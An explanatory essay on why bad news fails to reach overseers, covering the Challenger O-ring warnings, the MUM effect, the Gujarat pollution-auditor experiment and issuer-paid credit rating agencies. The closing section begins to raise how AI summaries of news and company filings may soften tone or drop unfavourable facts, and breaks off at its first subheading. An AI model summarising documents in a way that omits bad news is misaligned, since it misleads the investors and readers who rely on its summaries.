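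A warning about temperature was also dropped before the Challenger loss. In February 1985, after the flight at 53°F, an 18-page briefing for Marshall's managers stated that low temperatures made leaks more likely and described the condition as acceptable. Nine days later, at NASA's top-level review for the next flight, the briefing had been reduced to a single chart that didn't mention temperature. The chart described the risk as acceptable, partly because each joint had a backup ring. In December 1982, however, NASA had formally stopped treating the second ring as a dependable backup.

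Someone who has to cut 18 pages to one will keep the conclusion, because the meeting has to approve it. The temperature data and the limits of the tests look like supporting detail and take up more room.

### Keeping quiet about bad news

Psychologists have tested whether people avoid passing on bad news even when they had no part in causing it. In *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information* (1970), Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser arranged for students to learn of a telephone message for another participant, who had not yet arrived. Some students learned that he should ring home for good news, and others that he should ring home for bad news. Those with bad news were less likely to give him the whole message and more often told him only to ring home. Rosen and Tesser called this the MUM effect, for keeping "mum about undesirable messages".

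In *The Reluctance to Transmit Bad News* (1987), Charles Bond and Evan Anderson studied why people hesitate to deliver bad news. Participants had to tell another student how he had done on an intelligence test. When he could see them, they took about twice as long to announce a failure as a success, but when he couldn't, the difference disappeared. They seem to have worried more about how they looked than about how he would feel. In a role-playing experiment on software projects, Keil, Im and Mähring (2007) found that American participants were more willing to report bad news if they could shift the blame, but found no clear effect among South Koreans.

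The MUM effect may help explain why nobody answered when Reinartz asked for objections and why Rocha didn't send his e-mail. But Boisjoly argued until nobody would listen, and Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz after the teleconference ended. The MUM effect also doesn't explain the most important failure, which was that Mulloy didn't tell Aldrich about their objections. By his own account, Mulloy didn't think he had any bad news to report.

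### Damage that had come to seem normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that over several years engineers and managers together came to regard O-ring damage as acceptable, and that NASA's managers were not knowingly gambling with the crew's lives or hiding the evidence. She calls this gradual acceptance the "normalisation of deviance". It begins when something happens that the design doesn't allow for. Engineers investigate and decide that it is tolerable, the next flight succeeds, and they judge the next instance against the damage they have already accepted.

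According to the Commission, the designers had expected no erosion of the O-rings, but in 1981 hot gas eroded one by 0.053 inches. By 1984 reviewers were prepared to accept 0.090 inches of erosion because a ring with a 0.095-inch cut had held in a test. Flights continued even after April 1985, when a ring in a booster's nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches, against a predicted maximum of 0.070.

Much of this was openly reported. Thiokol called the O-ring damage acceptable in its briefings. In August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall gave NASA headquarters a detailed history of the damage and recommended that flights continue. The Commission thought that this briefing alone should have led NASA to fix the problem before the next flight. In December McDonald asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although work on a solution was unfinished. This supports Vaughan's account, because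 headquarters had much of the bad news five months before the accident and let flights continue.

Other information did not reach senior managers. After the nozzle damage, Marshall placed a formal constraint on further launches, and Mulloy waived it six times in a row. Neither Moore nor Aldrich knew of the constraint or the waivers. Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, believed the company should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the joint, but admitted he hadn't told the right people.

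Vaughan's account therefore explains the years before the accident better than the last night. By then Thiokol's engineers no longer accepted the risk, and Aldrich needed to know that. Still, years of tolerated damage probably made Mulloy more inclined to treat their objection as routine. Similarly, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board described a "pattern of acceptance" in which foam strikes were tolerated without enough engineering justification. Protecting people who report bad news does little good when they have come to see such damage as normal.

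### An outsider who asked the engineers

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, arranged a briefing from engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory before the Commission first met. The second line of his notes mentioned scorched O-rings, he recalls in a lecture published in Caltech's magazine (Feynman, 1987). At the first public hearing, NASA officials told him only a small part of what he had learned from the engineers. He asked to talk to technical staff directly, and the chairman, William Rogers, resisted for some time before agreeing.

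Feynman spent a day at NASA headquarters being briefed on the engines and the seals. He read on one slide that the lack of a good second seal was "most critical", and further down that it was safe to continue flying. He asked what analysis supported the second statement and learned that it was a computer model, which he didn't trust. The idea that cold might have stiffened the rubber came from another commissioner, General Kutyna.

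Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure per mission |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
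| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Feynman made his own rough estimate of the risk of engine failure. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds, or 500 missions of 500 seconds each, and had failed seriously about 16 times. Only three of those failures came in the second half of that time, so he allowed for at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, or 1 in 500 per engine per mission. Known but unsolved faults would add to that risk.

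Engineers' estimates also differed from each other. Rocketdyne's engineers, who were judging their own company's product, were over 30 times as optimistic as Marshall's. Some of Feynman's evidence also came from informal interviews after the accident, when engineers had good reason to be pessimistic. But the shuttle lost 2 of its 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, which is far closer to the engineers' overall figure than to management's.

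### The five questions

NASA employed safety staff whose job was to notice what Feynman noticed, and the Rogers Commission was surprised that no witness had mentioned them in many hours of testimony. At Marshall, the safety staff reported to the director in charge of developing the hardware. At headquarters, the chief engineer had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth.

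| | NASA's safety staff, 1986 | Rogers Commission | Columbia Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the source? | NASA, often the managers whose work they checked | The president | NASA's administrator |
| Who pays it? | NASA | The federal government | Largely NASA |
| What may it see? | Problem reports, but nobody invited them to the teleconference | Documents and sworn witnesses | Documents, witnesses, debris and its own tests |
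| Who controls what it publishes? | NASA | The Commission and the president | The Board |
| Does anyone check it? | Hardly anyone | Congress | Congress |

Independence alone would not have made the safety staff useful. They had the O-ring data but never looked for a trend. Five weeks after the accident, their problem reports still listed the joint as having a dependable backup. A 1983 rule change, proposed by the safety director at the Johnson Space Center, also ended the requirement to report most booster problems to Aldrich's level.

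The House Committee on Science and Technology carried out its own inquiry into the Challenger loss and reviewed the work of both the Rogers Commission and NASA. The Columbia Board was formally less independent than the Rogers Commission, because the head of NASA had set it up. Even so, it widened its own mandate to cover NASA's history, budgets and culture, according to its text on Spaceflight Now, and it blamed the organisation as well as the foam. The Board probably found it easier to be frank than a safety officer would have, since seven people had died, the press was watching, and none of its members needed Ham's approval for their next job.

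## Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Columbia Board was frank about NASA, but one board can't show how much independence matters. A better test would take many similar auditors, randomly choose some to be independent, and check whose reports were true. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran such a test in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

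### Audits that cost less than the measurements

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat sued the state for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal. The High Court ordered outside audits of the most polluting plants, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) by 3ie, which funds evaluations of public programmes and helped pay for the evaluation of this one. From 1996 these plants had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor spent about a day at the plant in each of three seasons, measured the pollution in its waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

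The court had foreseen that auditors might favour their clients. An audit firm could serve the same plant for no more than three years in a row, its teams had to renew their certification every two years, and the board could strike it off for inaccurate reports. But the plant still chose the auditor and agreed the fee, much as companies choose and pay the agencies that rate their credit.

Plants said they paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, or roughly $480 at the time. A proper audit of a textile mill, the most common type of plant in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At such prices, most auditors could make money only by skipping some measurements, and a plant that wanted a favourable report had no reason to object.

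The board thought the reports too inaccurate to act on and barely reviewed them. Dye manufacturers asked the High Court to scrap the audits, partly because the board didn't follow up on them. In 2010 the court refused and told the board not to let the data "collect dust", according to an article carried by CAIN India.

### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that the researchers judged subject to the audit rule. For the 2009 and 2010 audits, they randomly assigned 233 plants to a reformed system and left the other 240 under the ordinary one.

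1. The researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the result.
2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever the report said.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not which plants they would cover.
4. In the second year only, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

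The colleges could not audit plants of this type themselves, so they had no clients among the plants to protect. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants under the ordinary system, without warning those plants' auditors or sharing the results with the board. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution again at 408 of the 473 plants.

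### Readings just below the limit

The legal limit for particulate matter, mostly dust and soot, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre of chimney gas. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit, while the back-checks found that 41% did. The auditors placed 73% of their readings between three quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings in that range.

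Bunching alone would not prove that the auditors were lying, since plants might clean up just enough to comply, or the state might have set the limit at a level most plants could barely meet. But in either case the true readings would also bunch, and they didn't. Duflo and colleagues could check this because they had a second measurement of the same chimneys. Ghanem and Zhang had no such check on the figures that Chinese cities reported, so they could find only a suspicious break in them.

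The auditors also reported too few very clean plants. An auditor who took real readings and altered them to favour the plant would have no reason to raise a very low one. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than measuring, which would mean that many auditors made up their readings.

Cleaning up for the auditor's visit can't explain much of the difference between the auditors' readings and the back-checks. Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their filters harder that day, while the back-checks came unannounced, so some of the low readings may have been honest. But plants under the reformed system also knew the audit dates, and their auditors' readings came much closer to the back-checks.

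The table covers all eight pollutants in the main analysis. Its percentages are calculated from the study's estimates. "Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| Share of readings | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Just below the limit, according to auditors | 37% | 18% |
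| Just below the limit, according to back-checks | 10% | 9% |

Under the ordinary system, 44 of every 100 readings were actually over the limit, and auditors reported about 15 as over. Under the reformed system, 38 were over and auditors reported 33. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Auditors in the reformed system still reported 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, while back-checks found only 14% in that range.

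### The same firms under two sets of rules

Audit firms volunteered for the reformed system, and more applied than the researchers needed. Honest firms may have been keener to join. The researchers could test this because some firms, including 15 of the 34 in the second year, worked under both systems at the same time.

Those firms' readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the reformed system than at plants in the ordinary one. The difference across all firms was 15 points, so better firms joining the reform can't explain the result. The same firm's readings of biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, were about 27 milligrams per litre higher under the reformed system, against a legal limit of 30.

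If the board struck off dishonest auditors but kept the rules, their replacements would probably hide violations too, because the same firm that reported violations at one plant was hiding them at another. Firms also probably didn't improve merely because they had more money or knew that researchers were studying them, since either should have improved their work at both kinds of plant.

The evidence is weaker on the most direct measure of honesty, the gap between an audit firm's readings and the back-checks. Within the same firm, this gap was again smaller under the reform, but a difference as large would arise by chance about 12% of the time. Firms may also have sent their most careful teams to the plants in the reformed system, though that would itself have been a response to the new terms.

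### Which part did the work?

The researchers introduced the first three changes together and say they had too few plants to test each one separately. Their argument that the parts depend on one another therefore rests mostly on reasoning about what an auditor stands to gain.

The researchers estimated that taking all the readings would cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than he had been spending, while the average payment rose by only 21,000. An auditor who kept inventing figures could keep the whole increase, so the higher fee was unlikely to make him honest unless he risked getting caught. Back-checks create that risk, but if plants still chose their auditors, being known as lenient would still bring an auditor work. Random assignment removes that advantage, but an auditor whose fee doesn't cover the measurements still has a reason to skip them.

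The accuracy bonus wasn't essential. Auditors in the reformed system reported higher pollution from the first season, when there was no bonus yet and no announced penalty for false readings. They may have feared losing their place in the scheme if their work was inaccurate.

The bonus may still have helped. During the first year, reported pollution at plants in the reformed system gradually fell, probably because the plants were getting cleaner. When the bonus began, reported pollution at these plants jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely readings vary), while at ordinary plants it stayed flat. Duflo and colleagues conclude that paying for accuracy had its own effect, but they acknowledge that this evidence is not experimental.

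The jump has other possible explanations. Auditors had just seen how the accuracy formula scored their first-year readings, and the researchers had drawn a new set of auditors for the plants. Pollution reported under the reformed system also started high and fell over the seasons in both years. Real pollution may follow this cycle, which would show up in the reports only where auditors actually measured it.

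Back-checks may also have improved accuracy independently of the other changes. Late in the experiment, back-checks began at ordinary plants, which still chose and paid their auditors. Audit firms that had recently been back-checked became more accurate at those plants, though the researchers call this evidence tentative.

The experiment shows that changing the terms a source works under can change its reports, even when the people and their access stay the same. It did not test the effect of changing only the payer.

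### Did pollution fall?

Pollution at plants in the reformed system averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives the fall as 28%. (All four researchers are affiliated with J-PAL, a research organisation.) Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

A few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary system account for part of the difference. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings shrinks the effect to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers argue against capping because those plants had long records of violations and other samples from them were also very dirty.

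The dirtiest plants cut their pollution, but the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The board's penalties may explain why. When its own inspectors found a plant less than 50% over the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the power in under 10% of cases. It did so in over 70% of cases when a plant was at more than ten times the limit. A truthful audit report therefore gave a plant slightly over the limit little reason to change.

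About three in ten plants filed no audit report, and the reform did not change that. The board could in theory close these plants, but they usually claimed the rule didn't apply to them. As in Dye's model, the board could therefore learn little from a missing report.

The researchers roughly estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They warn that these figures are far from definitive and leave out some of the plants' costs. The study also covered only two years, and the colleges might eventually begin to collude with the auditors they check.

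### Sending more inspectors

The board could have sent its own inspectors to plants more often instead of reforming the audits. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, with an experiment that ran alongside the first. According to J-PAL's summary, it covered 960 plants and assigned 481 of them to extra inspections. Each of these was guaranteed a visit in the first quarter of the year and had a two-in-three chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year.

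The extra visits achieved little. The 2014 version of *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* reports that these plants were more than twice as likely to receive an inspection and a citation for breaking the limits. But the board was no more likely to find plants polluting at five times the limit or more, or to impose costly penalties. The published version reports that compliance rose only slightly.

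The researchers blame poor targeting. When the board chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. The extra visits went to randomly chosen plants, so most reached plants the board had sensibly been ignoring. In simulations by Duflo and colleagues, inspections the board targeted cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

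Random selection worked better for the back-checks than for the inspections. Auditors who can't predict which readings someone will repeat have to take care with all of them, whereas inspectors looking for the worst polluters do better to go where they expect trouble. The 2018 study also found that the board had poor information about plants, and more truthful audits could help it decide where to send its inspectors.

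### What Gujarat kept

The board's leaders approved the reform in 2012, but the High Court had ordered the original audits and had to agree to any change. The board issued its new rules on 23 January 2015, according to 3ie. Since March 2015, software has assigned auditors to plants at random, and neither the plants nor the board's officials can influence the draw. Plants pay a set fee. A board notice summarised in Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020) shows that random assignment was still in use for 2020–21.

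The board had also approved back-checks, this time by academic auditors, but it had not introduced them by 2019. Officials read the reports themselves instead. A former official told 3ie that the board had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions and left the rest for later. 3ie suspects the obstacle was money, staffing or the influence of existing auditors.

Omitting back-checks is a serious flaw. An auditor whom the plant can't choose has less reason to report in its favor, but if his fee is the same whatever he does, he earns most by skipping the visit and inventing the figures. Without back-checks, the board can't tell how many of its auditors do this.

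| | Before the reform | In the experiment | Gujarat since 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the source? | The plant | Researchers, by lot | The board's software, by lot |
| Who pays it? | The plant, at an agreed price | A central fund, at a set rate and later by accuracy | The plant, at a set fee |
| What may it see? | The plant's equipment and emissions on days arranged beforehand | The same | The plant's processes, emissions and safety measures |
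| Who controls what it publishes? | The report went to the plant and the board | The same | The plant uploads the report to the board's system |
| Does anyone check it? | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings | Officials read the reports, with no repeat measurements as of 2019 |

India's Comptroller and Auditor General later examined how well the scheme was working. In every case it checked, auditors had measured noise only in the daytime, and the board had not raised such lapses with them. The state government replied in January 2022 that it would consider making the audit reports public.

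### Copies elsewhere

Regulators in the Indian states of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh consulted widely on versions of the scheme but made no changes. As of 2019, plants there certified their own compliance once a year. Gujarat already had auditors and a court order requiring audits, while these states would have had to build an audit system from scratch. 3ie reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency cited the Gujarat findings in official guidance as an example of effective independent verification.

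India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national Environment Audit Rules, which took effect on 29 August 2025. They require auditors to be assigned at random and forbid them to audit companies in which they have a financial interest. Auditors who conceal or falsify data can lose their registration. However, the rules list audits assigned by the company itself among an auditor's tasks, and don't explain how this fits with random assignment.

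The rules leave the fee and the method of payment to later guidelines, so they don't settle whether the money will pass through a central fund. They also require auditors to keep all project information confidential unless they have permission to disclose it. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal commentary, warns that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility. A designated agency must monitor the auditors' performance, but the rules don't require anyone to return to a plant and repeat a measurement.

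## Credit rating agencies paid by the firms they rate

A company that borrows by selling bonds usually pays a credit rating agency to judge how likely it is to repay, much as Gujarat's factories paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The agency grades the bond from AAA for the safest down to D for a bond in default. Plus and minus signs divide most grades into smaller steps, called notches. Bonds rated BBB− or higher are "investment grade", and the rest are "speculative grade", or junk.

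The overseers here are the investors who lend the money, and the bad news is that a borrower may not pay it back.

### Why investors depend on a few agencies

An insurer that owns thousands of bonds can't examine every company behind them, so a single familiar rating scale saves it a great deal of work. Regulation gives it another reason to use ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011) explain in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* that the amount of capital banks and insurers need depends on the ratings of the bonds they own, and that some institutions may hold only investment-grade bonds. A company whose rating falls from BBB− to BB+ therefore loses some buyers even if they still think its bonds are sound.

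Agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. But investors who hadn't paid could get the ratings from those who had (Financial History, 2015), and cheap photocopying made this easier. In the early 1970s the agencies began to charge the issuers (the companies selling the bonds) and give the ratings away.

In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, tied stockbroking firms' capital requirements to bond ratings. It worried that firms would seek out unreliable agencies, so it drew up a list of agencies whose ratings counted. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch joined at once. By 2008 the list had ten agencies, but three still had more than 90% of the market. Paul Atkins, then an SEC commissioner and from 2025 its chairman, said that year that the SEC's approach had unintentionally limited competition.

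In 2008 S&P charged companies up to 0.0425% of the amount borrowed to rate their bonds, or $212,500 for a $500 million bond. The issuer wants a high rating because it lowers the interest it has to pay, and the agency wants to be hired to rate the issuer's next bond. The agency also has a reason to be accurate, because it can't sell ratings that nobody believes. But its mistakes come to light slowly, since it may rate a bond ten or twenty years before the final payment is due.

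### Shopping for the best opinion

Published ratings can be too high even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies examine a bond that deserves an A. Each is equally likely to rate it a notch too low, correctly, or a notch too high, and their errors are independent. The issuer sees all three ratings privately and publishes only the highest.

At least one agency will be a notch too high in 19 cases out of 27, and all three will be too low in only one. The published rating is therefore too high by an average of (19 − 1) / 27, or two thirds of a notch, even though no agency is biased. Economists call this "ratings shopping".

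In 2009, Skreta and Veldkamp asked why ratings had become inflated only recently, when issuers had been paying for them since the 1970s. They argued that the assets had become more complex. Agencies agree about a simple bond, so an issuer gains little by asking several of them, but they disagree more about a security backed by thousands of mortgages. The table shows the effect in the invented example, where errors are equally likely in either direction.

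| Opinions the issuer can choose from | Average inflation if each agency errs one time in ten | Average inflation if each agency errs two times in three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.10 notches | 0.44 notches |
| 3 | 0.14 notches | 0.67 notches |
| 5 | 0.23 notches | 0.86 notches |

An investor who knew that the issuer had asked three agencies for a rating could subtract two thirds of a notch from the published one. Usually she sees only the published rating and can't tell whether any other agency gave an opinion. The director in Dye's model had the same difficulty with silent managers. Even if she knew about the other opinions, a bank calculating its required capital would still have to use the published rating.

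Shopping for a favourable rating is much harder with ordinary American corporate bonds. Becker and Milbourn point out that Moody's and S&P rate essentially all of those sold to the public, whether or not the issuer pays, and can do so from published accounts. For mortgage securities and other "structured products", the agencies need data from the issuer, who can prevent an unwelcome rating by withholding the data. Studies of corporate bonds therefore mostly test whether payment affects the agencies' own judgement.

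### When S&P began to charge issuers

Moody's started charging issuers for ratings in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. For the four years in between, both agencies rated the same bonds, but only Moody's charged the issuers. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses this difference to study corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978, with Moody's rating of each bond as the benchmark for S&P's.

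While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the two no longer differed. A general improvement in companies' finances can't explain this, because it would have raised Moody's ratings of the same bonds too. The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a whole category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this rise lowered the interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point, saving an issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

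S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating, such as those of lower credit quality. This looks like favouritism towards valuable customers.

But a higher rating may also be more accurate. An agency working for the issuer can see confidential plans and forecasts, so S&P may have gained better information when it began charging issuers. Bonsall (2014) studied the same switches in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*. According to the abstract, agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting default, compared with agencies paid by investors. Bonsall therefore interprets the higher ratings as better informed.

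Both accounts may be partly right. Confidential information could have made S&P's ratings more accurate overall while S&P still favored its best customers in doubtful cases. Private information also probably matters most for weaker companies, so the pattern across bonds doesn't rule out Bonsall's explanation. Jiang and colleagues show that ratings rose when the payer changed, but the back-checks in Gujarat could also show which readings were false.

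### When Fitch competed for the same customers

Fitch was a minor agency in corporate bonds until the late 1990s, when it grew through mergers and acquisitions. In the typical industry, it issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Between the first and second halves of Becker and Milbourn's 1995–2006 sample, its share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate but only from 12% to 15% in air, water, truck and pipeline transport. Becker and Milbourn compared how S&P's and Moody's ratings changed in industries where Fitch's share grew more and in those where it grew less.

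They tested the quality of the ratings in three ways.

- Ratings were higher where Fitch had a larger share. An increase of 14 percentage points went with a one-notch upgrade for about one company in five. The estimate fell to about one in nine when they followed the same companies over time and allowed for changes in their finances.
- Ratings revealed less about what investors thought of a bond. The link between a bond's rating and its yield (the return investors demand) was about a third weaker where Fitch's share was high than where it was low.
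- Ratings were worse at predicting default. With little competition, speculative-grade companies were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade ones to default within three years. With strong competition, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

The last contrast is striking, but it relies on fewer than 200 cases because only about 1% of the observations ended in default. It also comes from just one version of the analysis.

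Becker and Milbourn found that companies' accounts predicted default no worse in the industries where Fitch grew fastest, which is evidence that default was not already harder to predict there. The bonds Fitch rated tended to have slightly lower ratings from the other two agencies, so Fitch did not simply pick highly rated bonds. The rise in ratings was also larger for companies with more debt, which care most about their ratings.

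Their preferred explanation is that competition made a good reputation less valuable. Suppose inflating a rating earns an agency an extra $1 million now but carries a 15% chance of exposure, which would cost it all its future profits. If those profits are worth $10 million, the expected loss is $1.5 million, so the agency stays honest. If a rival takes enough business to cut those profits to $6 million, the expected loss falls to $0.9 million, which is less than the $1 million the agency gains by inflating the rating.

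### A challenge to the Fitch result

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, reexamined the relation between Fitch's market share and rating levels. They worried that unobserved features of an industry might affect both. After controlling for these features, they found no relation and concluded that competition had not inflated ratings.

This casts serious doubt on the claim about higher ratings. It is less directly relevant to the findings about yields and default, which concern how well ratings separate good borrowers from bad ones. But those findings also use Fitch's share to measure competition, so they may be misleading too if that share mostly reflects something else about an industry.

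Evidence from other markets is mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examined ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016. S&P's and Moody's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. Becker and Milbourn cite work on insurance companies which found that the content of ratings improved when S&P arrived as a second rater. So an extra agency paid by issuers doesn't always make ratings worse. In corporate bonds, though, neither side of the dispute has shown that Fitch's growth improved ratings, as many regulators had expected competition to do.

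### A rival paid by investors

Egan-Jones, a small American agency, built its business on selling ratings to investors. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?*, compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones began to cover it, and found that they responded more to changes in credit risk afterwards. The market also reacted more when S&P changed a rating, according to the CFA Institute's digest of the study, *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating* (2014).

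Xia attributes the improvement to S&P's concern for its reputation. Unlike Fitch, an investor-paid rival doesn't compete for the issuer's fees, so S&P's future profits in the invented example stay at $10 million. If the rival warns of a problem that S&P has missed, the chance of exposure might rise from 15% to 25%, which would raise the expected cost of inflating a rating from $1.5 million to $2.5 million.

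If both results hold, adding a rater paid by issuers coincided with worse ratings, and adding one paid by investors with better ratings. That fits the models with several advisers, in which a second source helps more if its interests differ from the first one's. Becker and Milbourn mention a similar contrast with stock analysts. Investors pay analysts indirectly, and another study found that competition among them had good effects.

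However, Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover and when, so the comparison is not an experiment. If Egan-Jones began covering companies just as investors were becoming worried about them, S&P might have paid closer attention anyway. Fitch was also far larger than Egan-Jones, and the two studies measured rating quality in different ways.

Egan-Jones may also have influenced the companies it rated. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* found that managers voluntarily released more bad news once the agency covered their firm. A manager gains less by staying silent if someone else is likely to tell investors. The increase was larger when issuer-paid agencies tended to inflate ratings and when managers had more reason to hide bad news.

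Investors seem to notice when the two kinds of agency disagree. *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* reports that they demand higher yields when the issuer-paid rating is more favourable, and that some firms then borrow from banks and similar lenders instead of selling bonds. One of its authors, James, discloses that S&P had hired him as an expert in litigation, though he says this did not affect the analysis.

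### Investors have interests too

An investor deciding whether to buy a bond wants an accurate rating, but one who already owns it may prefer a high rating. Insurers have a particular reason to like generous ratings on high-yield bonds, because they can earn the extra interest without holding the extra capital that lower ratings would require.

*Conflict of Interest in Investor-paid Credit Ratings (2022)* looked for conflicts of interest in the ratings of Egan-Jones, which American insurance regulators accept when they set capital requirements. The agency rated bonds with higher yields more favourably, especially the kinds of bonds that insurers usually buy. In an experiment in *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest (2018)*, the client's position biased participants' ratings, but less when the rated company had more sophisticated investors.

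Egan-Jones is paid by investors, but it was not the most accurate agency in Qin and Zhou's (2025) *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, which compared it with three issuer-paid agencies. S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones's, while Fitch's were more lenient and no more accurate, so who pays an agency doesn't alone explain how strict it is. This doesn't contradict Xia, because competition from Egan-Jones can make S&P more careful even if Egan-Jones's own ratings are less accurate.

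Investor-paid agencies also have trouble staying in business. In the model in Bongaerts's *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* (2019), they produce more accurate ratings but don't take over the market, partly because other investors benefit without paying. Photocopying caused much the same problem in the 1970s.

### Reforms after 2008

During the financial crisis, agencies had to downgrade many mortgage securities they had rated AAA. Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd–Frank Act, which required federal regulators to remove references to ratings from their rules so that investors would depend less on ratings. It also required the SEC to examine every recognised agency each year. Later SEC rules prohibited agencies from letting sales considerations influence a rating.

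Under another SEC rule, an agency hired to rate a structured product must let other recognised agencies know, and the issuer must give them the same data if they ask. A rival can then publish an opinion the issuer didn't want. But it has to do the work without a fee, so access may not produce many extra ratings.

The most ambitious proposal would have stopped issuers from choosing the agency. In May 2010 the Senate voted for Senator Al Franken's amendment, under which a board overseen by the SEC would assign an agency to produce the first rating of each structured product. The issuer would still pay for the rating. Gujarat has used a similar system since 2015.

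Negotiators from the two houses of Congress replaced the amendment with an order for the SEC to study the idea. Opponents argued that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to compete on quality, and that investors might take an assigned rating as government-approved when the law was meant to reduce their reliance on ratings. SEC staff set out the options in a December 2012 report. The SEC held a public discussion the following year but didn't create the board.

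The objection about quality is serious, because assigning agencies without back-checking their ratings doesn't reward accuracy. A board could have favoured agencies with good records, but defaults are rare and slow to arrive, so it might have needed years to tell whether a good record reflected care or luck.

According to the Progressive Policy Institute, two SEC advisory committees were examining the agencies' business models before the pandemic, including whether being paid by issuers leads them to inflate ratings or delay downgrades. Issuers still pay all three of the largest agencies. Closer supervision may have helped somewhat. The study of government ratings found that regulatory pressure weakened agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

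### The five questions

| | Agency paid by issuers | Agency paid by investors |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the source? | The issuer, though S&P and Moody's rate nearly all public US corporate bonds anyway | Investors, who decide whether to subscribe |
| Who pays it? | The issuer | Investors, some of whom already own the bonds |
| What may it see? | Public accounts and whatever confidential information the issuer provides | Mostly public information |
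| Who controls what it publishes? | The agency, though an issuer of structured products can avoid an unwelcome rating | The agency, which sells its ratings to subscribers |
| Does anyone check it? | The SEC examines its procedures, and defaults eventually test its ratings | The same |

The Gujarat reform changed who paid the auditors without reducing what they could see. Bond investors face a harder choice, because an agency that doesn't work for the issuer usually loses access to the issuer's confidential information. Having an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency rate the same company avoids some of this problem. The issuer-paid agency can use what the company tells it in private, and the investor-paid agency can embarrass its rival if the rival's rating looks too generous.

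## AI summaries of news and company filings

A credit rating reduces what an agency knows about a borrower to a few letters. Large language models, AI systems trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it, now condense almost any document, though less drastically. Investors use them to shorten company filings, and several web browsers will summarise a news article on request.

Shortening a document can by itself mislead an overseer if it removes more bad news than good. Explanations based on pay and career risk don't easily apply to a language model, because it has no job to lose and doesn't depend on the document's author for its next fee.

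### Softer tone, omitted facts and lost caveats

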